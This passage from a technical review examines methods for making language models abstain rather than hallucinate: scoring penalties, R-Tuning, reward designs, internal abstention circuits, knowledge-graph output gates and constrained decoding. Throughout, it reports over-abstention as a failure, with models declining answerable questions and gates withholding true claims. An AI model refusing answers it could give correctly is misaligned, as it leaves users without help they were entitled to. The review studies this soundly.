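Some scores already penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point to the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The main score of AA-Omniscience, the benchmark described earlier, also subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Both fix the confidence target at 50%, whereas the open-rubric proposal would test a model at several targets. Even this single penalty reverses the order of the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini's net score is about −5 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's is about −56, both below the zero a model would get by never answering.

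### Telling a model the penalty

GPT-5-mini can offer a guess on questions where it otherwise abstains. Its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when the prompt offered credit only for correct answers and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction.

The instruction replaced 61.7 points of abstention with 5.8 points of correct answers and 55.9 points of errors. If the model's other answers stayed about the same, roughly nine in ten of those abstentions had been warranted. That is a high abstention precision for a model that declined almost two thirds of the questions, though SimpleQA's great difficulty for the model contributed to it.

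Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA, with and without a check. For the check, the model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table below shows the score without the check, then with it. The maximum score is 1.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
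|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check improves every model's net score, but a developer who looked only at the first column would reject it. With the rule stated, accuracy no longer falls, but that test used a different check. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The third column therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little with guessing, not that the abstention method no longer lowers accuracy.

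Stating the penalty helped every model, even without the check. Grok 4's net score, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated target went up, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence target. A model could learn to follow a target when one is stated but keep guessing in ordinary conversation, so tests without a stated target are still useful.

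### Supervised training

Researchers first trained models to abstain by using examples. In R-Tuning, they asked a model questions with known answers, replaced the answers to those it got wrong with "I don't know", and trained the model on the edited set. They wanted the model to learn what the questions it got wrong had in common, and to abstain on new questions of that kind.

The labels depend on the model, because another model would fail on different questions. They also depend on how one defines not knowing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a version of R-Tuning that samples 256 answers to each training question and relabels the question only if all of them are wrong. A question the model gets right once in 256 attempts therefore keeps its answer, and the training teaches the model to answer it.

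In their tests, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers but also reduced correct answers substantially. The results are averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3% and correct answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 33.5% and correct answers from 32.1% to 19.9%.

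### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The model generates a group of responses to each question, and a verifier scores them. The training method, GRPO, then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This makes responses that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

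Suppose a group of eight contains five correct answers, two wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375. The abstention's reward of 0 is below the average, so training makes abstaining on this question less likely. With two correct answers and five wrong ones, the average is −0.375, and training makes abstaining more likely. In general, the method encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the confidence rule with *t* = 0.5 and *p* estimated from the model's repeated attempts.

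The usual reward for this kind of training is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so an abstention earns the same as an error. If any answer in the group is correct, abstaining is below average. If none is, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Abstention can therefore only lose ground, and in the experiments this reward almost eliminated it:

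| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
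| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The three-way reward removed more than half of Llama's errors and reduced correct answers by only about one per 100 questions for Llama and about four for Qwen. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised the number of correct answers, so compared with that training, the three-way reward produced about six fewer correct answers per 100 questions for Llama and ten fewer for Qwen. For most factual uses the three-way reward would still be better, since Llama makes 43 fewer errors.

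The results were weaker on MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. Llama with the three-way reward abstained on about three quarters of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about twice as often as it was right (16.0% of all questions versus 8.2%).

### How large should the reward for abstaining be?

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and varied the reward *r* for "I don't know". If *p* is the probability of answering correctly, the expected reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*), which exceeds *r* when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams.

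| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Expected rewards explain much of this. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at *r* = −0.5 abstaining never beats guessing, and neither model abstained. At *r* = 0.3, always abstaining earns 0.3 per question. Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly before training, so always answering would earn it −0.06. Unless it can identify the questions it would get right, its best policy is to always abstain, which it did. Qwen started at 67.5%, so always answering would earn it 0.35, slightly more than always abstaining,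 and training gave it less incentive to abstain on every question.

Qwen did learn to choose which questions to answer. At the highest reward, it was right on about 82% of the questions it answered, up from 67.5% before training, whereas abstaining at random would have left this figure unchanged. But its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0% of all questions while its errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, so it lost almost one correct answer for every error it avoided. Jha and colleagues describe moderate rewards as reducing errors without severe loss of accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of nearly 20 points. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by as much as ten points.

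The same method failed in a different way on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems with open answers. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of the problems, even though the prompt allowed it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model produces, and there were almost no abstentions to reward. The trained model never abstained, although its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 66.0%.

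To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". This teaches the model the phrase, and it then has to learn from the reward when to use it. After both steps, the model answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. It was right on 57% of the problems it answered, compared with 66% for the model that never abstained. A version that used R-Tuning for the first step was right on only 39% of the problems it answered. Both models had learned to abstain often, but not on the problems they were likely to get wrong.

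Another approach rewards a model for stating an accurate confidence. Suppose the model attaches a confidence *q* to its answer, and loses (1 − *q*)² points if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines a term of this kind with the usual reward for correct answers. The user can then decide how much confidence to require before accepting an answer.

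Good calibration is not enough. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Some users would ignore the warning and believe the answer, so withholding the answer may be better.

### Does a model have a signal of its own ignorance?

Training can only teach a model to abstain on the right questions if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. One sign of this difference is disagreement between repeated answers. Wei and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B before any extra training and took the majority answer. With more samples, errors fell, while correct answers and abstentions both rose. After the model was fine-tuned for accuracy alone, the abstentions almost disappeared.

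In 2025, Anthropic also looked for the signal directly by studying circuits inside one of its Claude models. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. The study described a circuit that is active by default and makes the model refuse to answer. When the model recognises a name, this refusal is suppressed by "known entity" features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a particular concept. If these features activate for a name the model recognises but knows little about, the model can invent an answer instead of refusing.

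Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They mixed answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which was missing.

Just before writing its first token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". The model should answer if this margin is positive and abstain if it is negative. In 97.6% of cases, the sign matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain.

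The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the model answered them.

To find out which parts of the network produce the margin, they gave each part an adjustable gate that could reduce its output to zero. The parts were attention heads, the separate units that carry out self-attention, and the blocks that process each token's vector between attention steps. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. When they added pressure to close every gate, the ones that stayed open belonged to parts that promote answering. When they added pressure to open every gate, the ones that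 stayed closed belonged to parts that promote abstention.

The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of each model's parts. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention tended to be in later ones, after the preference for answering had built up.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the abstention-promoting parts, which switched 17.1% of cases from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. Strengthening the same parts by up to three times reduced wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answer-promoting parts reduced wrongful abstentions to 21.0% but raised wrongful answers to 41.8%. So these parts affect the decision, but adjusting their strength mostly exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

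Unexpectedly, removing the parts that promote answering also made the models answer more often, with 31.7% of cases switching to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These parts apparently help to distinguish the two, so "answer-promoting" is too simple a description.

Finally, the researchers trained a small separate network to decide whether to abstain based on the individual contributions of these parts. Its decisions were correct about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The model sums the contributions before it chooses a token, which loses some of the useful information.

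### How much this says about transformers

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a transformer cannot withhold an answer. All ten models contained parts that make abstention more likely, and changing those parts changed the models' behaviour. Even if an abstention is only a text pattern, as Ackermann and Emanuilov argue, its probability in these models depended on internal information about the question.

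These results count less against the weaker claim that a transformer can't be relied on to abstain. Even when Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the parts that promote abstention by 1,000, the rate of wrongful answers stayed well above zero. The small network that did better is an addition to the model, although it uses only what the model has already computed.

Most of the questions in the study were also unanswerable for anyone, or for anyone with the same documents. Recognising that a passage doesn't mention a date is different from recognising that one has never learned somebody's birthday. Nguyen and colleagues say they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the birthday and dissertation errors described earlier. The evidence on those errors comes from the Anthropic study, the disagreement between repeated answers, and the training experiments, where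 models learned to abstain on factual questions they would mostly have got wrong.

### Where learned abstention breaks down

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), subtitled *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*, tests whether models abstain when they should. Nguyen and colleagues cite it and two similar benchmarks as evidence that even leading models don't abstain reliably. The difficult cases include questions about the unknown future, questions with a false premise, and questions that leave out necessary information, such as "How long is the flight?" with no origin or destination. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem.

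More reasoning doesn't help, even though it gives a model more chances to detect that a question has no answer. The right-or-wrong reward is probably part of the reason. Developers often use it to train reasoning on mathematics and programming, and in Wei and colleagues' experiments it almost eliminated abstention. But reasoning doesn't always suppress abstention. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and o4-mini on 2.6%, although both reason before they answer.

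Abstaining is harder on unfamiliar kinds of question, because the model has to detect missing knowledge in a form it wasn't trained on. On two sets of questions that it had not trained on, the small network of Nguyen and colleagues still beat the margin for every model, but by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12.2 on the familiar sets. On SelfAware, one of the new sets, it was wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

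Models can also abstain too much. The ten models in that study wrongly declined almost a third of the answerable questions before any further training, and R-Tuning eliminated more than half of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers. The usual scores can hide this problem. Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience, but its published score doesn't show how often it abstained on questions it could have answered. To find out, someone would have to make Argon guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, and count how many of the guesses were right.

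## Can a separate checker stop false claims before they reach the user?

Learned abstention may fail on unfamiliar questions, so an output gate such as the Licensing Oracle decides whether to abstain instead of leaving that to the model. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) calls the Oracle a "necessary and sufficient" solution in fields whose facts fit into a knowledge graph.

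### How the Licensing Oracle works

The main graph in their experiments has 118,047 triples about 9,538 rivers. Most of the data comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The system handles a question in five stages:

1. A program finds the subject of the question in the graph and collects the triples within three links of it.
2. A language model receives these triples along with the question and drafts an answer.
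3. A smaller model called GLiNER finds the names in the draft, and the program matches the verbs to relations in the graph. Together these give a list of claims in the form of triples.
4. The program looks up each claim in the graph, then tests it against a set of written rules.
5. If every claim passes, the user sees the draft. If any claim fails, the user sees "I don't know".

Suppose someone asks who influenced Aristotle. The graph contains (Aristotle, influenced by, Plato), and the program puts this triple in the prompt, but the model still drafts "Aristotle was influenced by Galileo". The extractor turns this into (Aristotle, influenced by, Galileo), the lookup finds no such triple, and the user gets "I don't know". The gate has stopped the false claim but hasn't corrected it, even though the graph contained a right answer.

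The rules are written in SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. *From RDF Graph Validation to RDF Dataset Validation with SHACL-DS* (Chiem Dao and Debruyne, 2025) describes it as the official web standard for validating a single graph of triples. Ackermann and Emanuilov list seven rules. A river's length, its discharge and the elevation of its source must all be above zero. Its source must be higher than its mouth, and its mouth can't be more than 100 metres below sea level. A tributary must itself be a river, and a river that crosses a US state must be in the United States.

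In the published pseudocode, the lookup comes first, so a claim reaches the rules only if it is already in the graph. The rules can therefore catch only mistakes in the graph. They could catch the Galileo claim only if someone had entered it in the graph by accident.

### How a bad rule blocks a true claim

Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest, as an example, a rule that two philosophers' lifespans should overlap if one influenced the other. The rule correctly rejects the claim that Galileo influenced Aristotle, who died in 322 BC.

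But applied literally, the rule would also reject Aristotle's influence on Thomas Aquinas, who was born in 1225 and wrote long commentaries on Aristotle. The user would get "I don't know" even though the lookup had found the triple. For the sample question about who influenced Immanuel Kant, the rule would exclude Leibniz, who died eight years before Kant was born, and every ancient philosopher.

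A better rule would require only that the influencer was born before the person they influenced died. It would still reject the claim that Galileo influenced Aristotle, but accept the claim that Aristotle influenced Aquinas. It isn't clear which version, if either, Ackermann and Emanuilov used in their test on philosophers, because the seven rules they list are all about rivers.

Those rules can also fail outside the area they were written for. The lowest point in the United States is 86 metres below sea level, so the limit of 100 metres rejects no true elevation there. The Jordan enters the Dead Sea more than 400 metres below sea level, so the same rule would reject a true statement of the elevation of the river's mouth.

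A checker with rules and no lookup would be much weaker, because a rule examines only the things it mentions. Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole* shows this with 300 small graphs containing invented terms, such as "priceBracket" in a vocabulary that has only "priceRange". Ordinary SHACL rules passed all 300. A check of every term against the vocabulary caught all 300 and raised no false alarms on 300 clean graphs. Tesseract Academy published the study itself and offers a tool that does the second check, but the result is unsurprising, since no rule covered the invented terms. The Licensing Oracle avoids this problem because it looks up each triple in the graph, and a triple with an invented relation won't be there.

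### The results on rivers and philosophers

Ackermann and Emanuilov generated 17,726 multiple-choice questions about US rivers, with up to five options each. They compared the Oracle with models working from memory, fine-tuned models, and ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant documents and puts them in the model's input.

| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
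| Claude Sonnet 4.5 from memory | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from memory | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with RAG | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Licensing Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B from memory | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuned on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |

The Oracle's abstention precision was 1.0, so every abstention counted as warranted. It gave no false answers to questions that the graph could not support, and every answer it released was correct. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, it had the same perfect scores and an accuracy of 89.0%.

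If these figures hold, the gate turned wrong answers into abstentions. Out of 100 questions, RAG answers 89.5 correctly and 10.5 wrongly, while the Oracle answers 89.1 correctly and abstains on the other 10.9. Systems A and B in the first section differ in almost exactly the same way. With a penalty of three points for each error, RAG would score 58 and the Oracle 89.

The rise from 50% to 89% came from giving the model the facts. The gate did not contribute to it, because the gate can only remove answers. Ackermann and Emanuilov did not report results for the graph system with its gate switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how many false answers the gate blocked.

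The Oracle rejected only 50% of the claims that broke a rule. Ackermann and Emanuilov present this as a sign that it successfully detects contradictions, but in their pseudocode any broken rule leads to "I don't know", so the figure should have been 100%.

### What the perfect scores measure

Ackermann and Emanuilov depart from the usual definition by counting an abstention as warranted if the graph does not support the claim, even when the answer would have been right. But the gate abstains exactly when it can't find the claim in the graph, so a score of 1.0 mostly shows that the program followed its instructions. If a river is 45 km long and the graph has no length for it, the gate will withhold the correct length, and the abstention will still count as warranted.

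They also count an abstention as warranted if the claim broke a rule. Under the literal lifespan rule, refusing to say that Aristotle influenced Aquinas would therefore count as a success. In their December paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov say perfect abstention precision means that every answer the Oracle permitted was correct. That is a different quantity, and a system can achieve either without the other.

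The result of zero false answers has a similar limitation. It comes from questions whose answers are not in the graph, so a working gate has nothing to release. The gate would release a false claim if the graph contained the same error, which is a realistic worry because a language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, mainly alternative names and missing measurements. If the model invented a river's length, the gate would release the invented figure and block the true one. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge this circularity and recommend testing the Oracle on data that people have checked.

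### Problems with the comparison

The systems did not answer the same questions. RAG answered 23,781, more than the data set contains, and the Oracle answered 16,626. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each condition once, and they rightly treat the 0.4-point difference between the two as noise.

Their published question set, *Licensing Oracle (experiments)* (2025), raises further doubts. The last option is the right answer in 80 of the first 100 questions. Unless they shuffled the options, a program that always picked the last one would score about 80% without knowing anything about rivers. The set also includes the Acharistsqali, which flows through the country of Georgia towards the Black Sea.

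At least 20 of the first 100 questions ask for facts that the graph doesn't seem to cover. One asks when Abrams Creek was poisoned to kill its native fish, and another asks how Abbe Creek got its name. The graph's download page, *Rivers Knowledge Graph with Formal Ontology and Constraints*, describes measurements, geographic relationships and administrative areas, but doesn't mention poisonings. If the rest of the set is similar and the description is complete, a strict gate would have to abstain on about a fifth of the questions, so its accuracy could not reach 89%. The graph may hold more than its description suggests, or some answers may have passed without a real check.

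The evidence that training fails is weaker still. Gemma 3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion weights, got 8.5% of the questions right after fine-tuning on the entire data set, while guessing among five options would give 20%. A model that scores far below chance on questions it has trained on probably has a problem with its training, its answer format or the scoring. Ackermann and Emanuilov instead take the result to support their view that fine-tuning can't ground a model in facts.

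The version that they trained to abstain had an abstention precision of 56.7%, which they call barely better than random. On the ordinary definition, a model that abstains at random has an abstention precision equal to the share of questions on which abstaining is right. For a model that knows 16.7% of the answers, this baseline would be about 83%, not 50%. A score of 56.7% would then be much worse than random, which doesn't fit the training results in the previous section and is another reason to suspect the set-up.

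Ackermann and Emanuilov write that "alternative architectural approaches remain possible", which is hard to reconcile with "necessary". They did not test a large model trained to abstain, or RAG with an instruction to say "I don't know" when the documents don't contain the answer. The gate is sufficient only if the graph is correct and contains everything users ask about, and the program turns each sentence into the right triple.

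### When the extractor gets the claim wrong

Ackermann and Emanuilov say in a footnote that the evaluation assumed perfect claim extraction. This is a big assumption, because the gate checks triples rather than the sentences the user reads. The extractor is also a learned model, so the guarantee depends on a component that can make mistakes.

The worst case is a claim that the extractor misses. The pseudocode checks each claim in the extracted list and releases the answer if none fails. If the list is empty, the answer therefore reaches the user unchecked. A safer program would abstain on an empty list, but it would also withhold harmless replies that contain no factual claims, such as a request to clarify the question.

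The extractor can also produce a true triple from a false sentence. Given "Aristotle was influenced by Galileo", an extractor that misses the passive voice might output (Aristotle, influenced, Galileo). That triple is true, since Galileo studied Aristotle's physics before rejecting much of it. If the graph contains the triple, the gate will release the false sentence.

Shared names can also lead the checker to approve false claims. The question set includes an Abrams Creek in Tennessee and another in Virginia, and the Virginia creek is 18.0 km long. If a model gives 18.0 km as the length of the Tennessee creek and the extractor keeps only "Abrams Creek", the lookup may find the Virginia creek's length and approve the claim. Ackermann and Emanuilov note that the Oracle can't yet resolve questions like "Which Colorado?".

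Other extraction errors block true claims. In the paper's example, the extractor turns "Colorado River is 2334 km long" into a length of "2334000" metres, while the graph stores "2334000.0". The numbers are equal, but a program that compares them character by character will find no match and abstain. Engineers can fix this case by converting numbers to a standard form. It is harder to decide whether "has its mouth at" and "flows into" mean the same thing, and the paper also lists this problem as a limitation.

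The gate also blocks conclusions that follow from several triples. One question in the set is where the water of the Acharistsqali ends up, given that it flows into the Çoruh and the Çoruh flows into the Black Sea. The answer is easy to infer, but the Oracle checks one triple at a time, so it will withhold the right answer unless the graph also has a triple linking the Acharistsqali directly to the Black Sea.

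Long answers make all of this worse because one failed claim blocks the entire draft. If each true claim has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, an answer with ten true claims passes only about 60% of the time. A gate could delete the failed sentences and release the rest, but the remaining sentences might be misleading or make no sense.

### A gate with no store of facts

Nobody has a knowledge graph for most of the questions people ask chatbots. Angelina Hintsanen's composite gate, described in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, instead looks for signs that an answer lacks support. It computes three numbers between 0 and 1:

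- *A* is agreement. The system generates three answers to the same question, and *A* is the share that agree with the majority.
- *P* is stability under paraphrase. The system rewords the question, asks it again, and measures how many words the two answers share.
- *C* is coverage by the context. It is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the documents supplied with the question, and it is zero if there are none.

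The gate combines them into a score for lack of support:

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

The gate blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. The composite version also adds an instruction for the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and withholds the answer if either the model abstains or the gate blocks it.

None of the three numbers measures truth, so the gate can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. Hintsanen tested this with questions that came with two contradictory sources. The models usually picked one source and stuck to it. On the errors that got through, *A* was at least 0.67, *P* at least 0.46 and *C* at least 0.26. An answer with the lowest value on all three would have

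*S* = 1 − (0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26)/3 = 1 − 0.463 ≈ 0.54

which is just below the threshold, so the gate releases it. The wrong answer even gets credit for support, since its words really do appear in one of the sources. Without the instruction, the gate let through answers to seven of the ten contradictory questions for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for whether the sources disagree.

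The contradictory questions were part of a set of 50. The set also had ten questions that the context answered, ten that it didn't, ten with related but useless documents, and ten unanswerable ones in which the user demanded a confident answer. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained or gave a wrong answer:

| Model | No protection | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
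|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction accounted for nearly all of the reduction in errors. Adding the gate did not reduce errors further for the two better models, and for GPT-3.5-turbo it reduced them from three questions to two. The instruction also caused GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each decline one of the ten answerable questions, whereas the gate alone let through correct answers to all ten.

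Abstaining was right on 40 of the 50 questions, so a system that never answers would score 80% on this test. The gate alone scored between 76% and 82%. The composite scored 96% to 98%, but so did the instruction alone on the two stronger models.

The best evidence for the gate comes from a second test, which used 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and no documents. When told to abstain if they had no evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on every question, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The gate alone blocked 98 to 100 answers for every model. Hintsanen concludes that the gate ensures a minimum level of abstention even when a model follows instructions poorly.

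However, this test counted every answer as a hallucination, including correct ones. With no documents, *C* is always zero, so even if all three answers agree, *P* must be at least 0.35 for the gate to release one. Two correct answers in different words could easily fall short of that. The test therefore shows that the gate blocks answers when there are no documents, but not that it distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

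The composite also needs 22 model calls for each question, compared with one for the instruction. Hintsanen says this is too expensive for casual conversation but might be worthwhile in medicine or law. Hintsanen also writes that the gate would have no value if larger tests found it no better than the instruction alone, which the 50-question test already found for two of the three models. All three models are old and come from OpenAI.

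### Checking an answer against its source

Many business tasks fall between these two cases. No graph covers the subject, but every answer should come from a particular document, such as an invoice. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe HALO, a system for such tasks from the software company FlowX.AI. They argue that a whole system enforces zero hallucination, and that it is not a property of a model. HALO surrounds the model with six layers, including retrieval from approved documents, checks on the output, abstention, and monitoring for a rise in errors.

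Its most distinctive check compares each extracted value with the document it came from. Suppose a model reads an invoice and reports a total of €1,234.56. The program gives 0.30 points if that figure appears in the text, 0.40 if it appears next to a label such as "Total Due", 0.15 if it is a valid amount of money and 0.15 if it is in a plausible range. The correct figure scores 1.00. If the model swapped two digits and wrote €1,243.56, only the last two tests would pass, for a score of 0.30, and the system would send the invoice to a person. The system can also check whether the items on the invoice add up to the total.

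This is a sensible way to check invoices, and it avoids asking a model how confident it is. The paper's example of an insurer that reduced its hallucination rate from 28% to 8% is hypothetical, and its figures are invented. In the actual experiment, Răduță and colleagues tested two parts of HALO, a simplified version of the matching program and a language model acting as a judge. They used 2,700 responses from the RAGTruth data set, in which people had marked every passage that the source contradicted or didn't support.

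Given one response with a hallucination and one without, the matching program ranked the one with the hallucination as riskier 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did better on responses written from structured records (67%) than on summaries and answers to questions (about 57%). The language-model judge scored about 84%, whether it was Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-mini.

At the threshold Răduță and colleagues chose, the matching program flagged 84% of the responses with hallucinations, but 58% of the responses it flagged were clean. They also tried withholding the half of the responses with the lowest matching scores. Out of every 100 responses, this withheld about 27 clean ones and 23 with hallucinations. The share of clean responses rose from 65.1% among all responses to 76.0% among those released, so almost a quarter of those released still contained a hallucination.

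The judge's success counts against the idea that only a program with fixed rules should do the checking. Such a program is predictable, but it may be consistently bad at recognising that two sentences mean the same thing. A language model handles paraphrase much better, although it can miss the same errors as the model it is judging, and its verdicts are not guaranteed to be correct.

HALO combines checks that fail in different ways, in the hope of getting the benefits of both. The argument is that a false claim escapes only if every check misses it, so the escape rate is the product of the individual miss rates. Two checkers that each miss 10% of false claims would then let through only 1%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If both miss the same claims, 10% still get through.

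In the experiment, averaging the scores of the matching program and the judge ranked responses slightly worse than the judge alone. Răduță and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, because a weak signal given equal weight can drag down a strong one. They suggest learning the weights from data, or blocking a response if either check rejects it. The second option would catch at least as many hallucinations as either check alone, but it would also withhold every clean response that either check wrongly rejects, and the matching program rejects many of them.

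## Can the constraint act inside the model while it writes?

An output gate can stop the claim that Galileo influenced Aristotle, but it can't supply the right answer, even when the graph lists Plato. Constrained decoding would block "Galileo" before the model writes it, so the model could write "Plato" instead. Other systems change the model itself, either by feeding facts into its attention or by training it to look facts up.

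### Blocking tokens that leave the store

A model's score for each token determines that token's probability. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could lead to a permitted output and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so that its probability is zero. It then rescales the rest. If *S* is the set of permitted tokens, a token *w* in *S* gets the probability

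*p*(*w*) / (sum of *p*(*v*) over all *v* in *S*)

To apply this to facts, a program can build the permitted set from a knowledge graph. Suppose the graph has four triples:

- (Danube, flows into, Black Sea)
- (Danube, passes through, Vienna)
- (Danube, passes through, Budapest)
- (Inn, flows into, Danube)

The program writes these as strings and arranges them in a prefix tree, where strings that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. "Danube" leads to "flows into" and "passes through", and "passes through" leads to "Vienna" and "Budapest". As the model writes, the program permits only the tokens that come next in the tree.

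Suppose someone asks which sea the Danube flows into. After "Danube flows into", a small model gives "Adriatic" a probability of 60% and "Black" 30% (the probabilities in these examples are invented). Only "Black" is on the tree, so its probability rises to 100% and the user gets the right answer. An output gate would probably have had to abstain.

Now suppose a user asks how long the Danube is. After "Danube", the model gives 90% probability to "is", as in "is 2,850 km long", 2% to "flows" and 1% to "passes". The tree doesn't contain the river's length, so the program blocks "is", and rescaling raises "flows" to 67% and "passes" to 33%. The model then answers that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, or that it passes through Vienna. Either statement is true and well supported, but doesn't answer the question.

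The developers can fix this by adding an "unknown" branch to the tree. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of how models choose between software tools, includes "None" among the permitted choices because a model can't abstain if the mask blocks every way of doing so. But the branch helps only if the model chooses it. If the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.5% in the Danube example, rescaling raises it to only 14%.

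*Truth-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a more direct method. Before rescaling, the system adds up the probabilities of the permitted tokens. If the total is below a threshold, it retrieves more facts, and it abstains if that doesn't help. With a threshold of 50%, the system would abstain on the question about length, where the total was only 3%. But it would also abstain on the question about the sea, where the total was 30%, although the store had the right answer.

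### Graph-constrained reasoning

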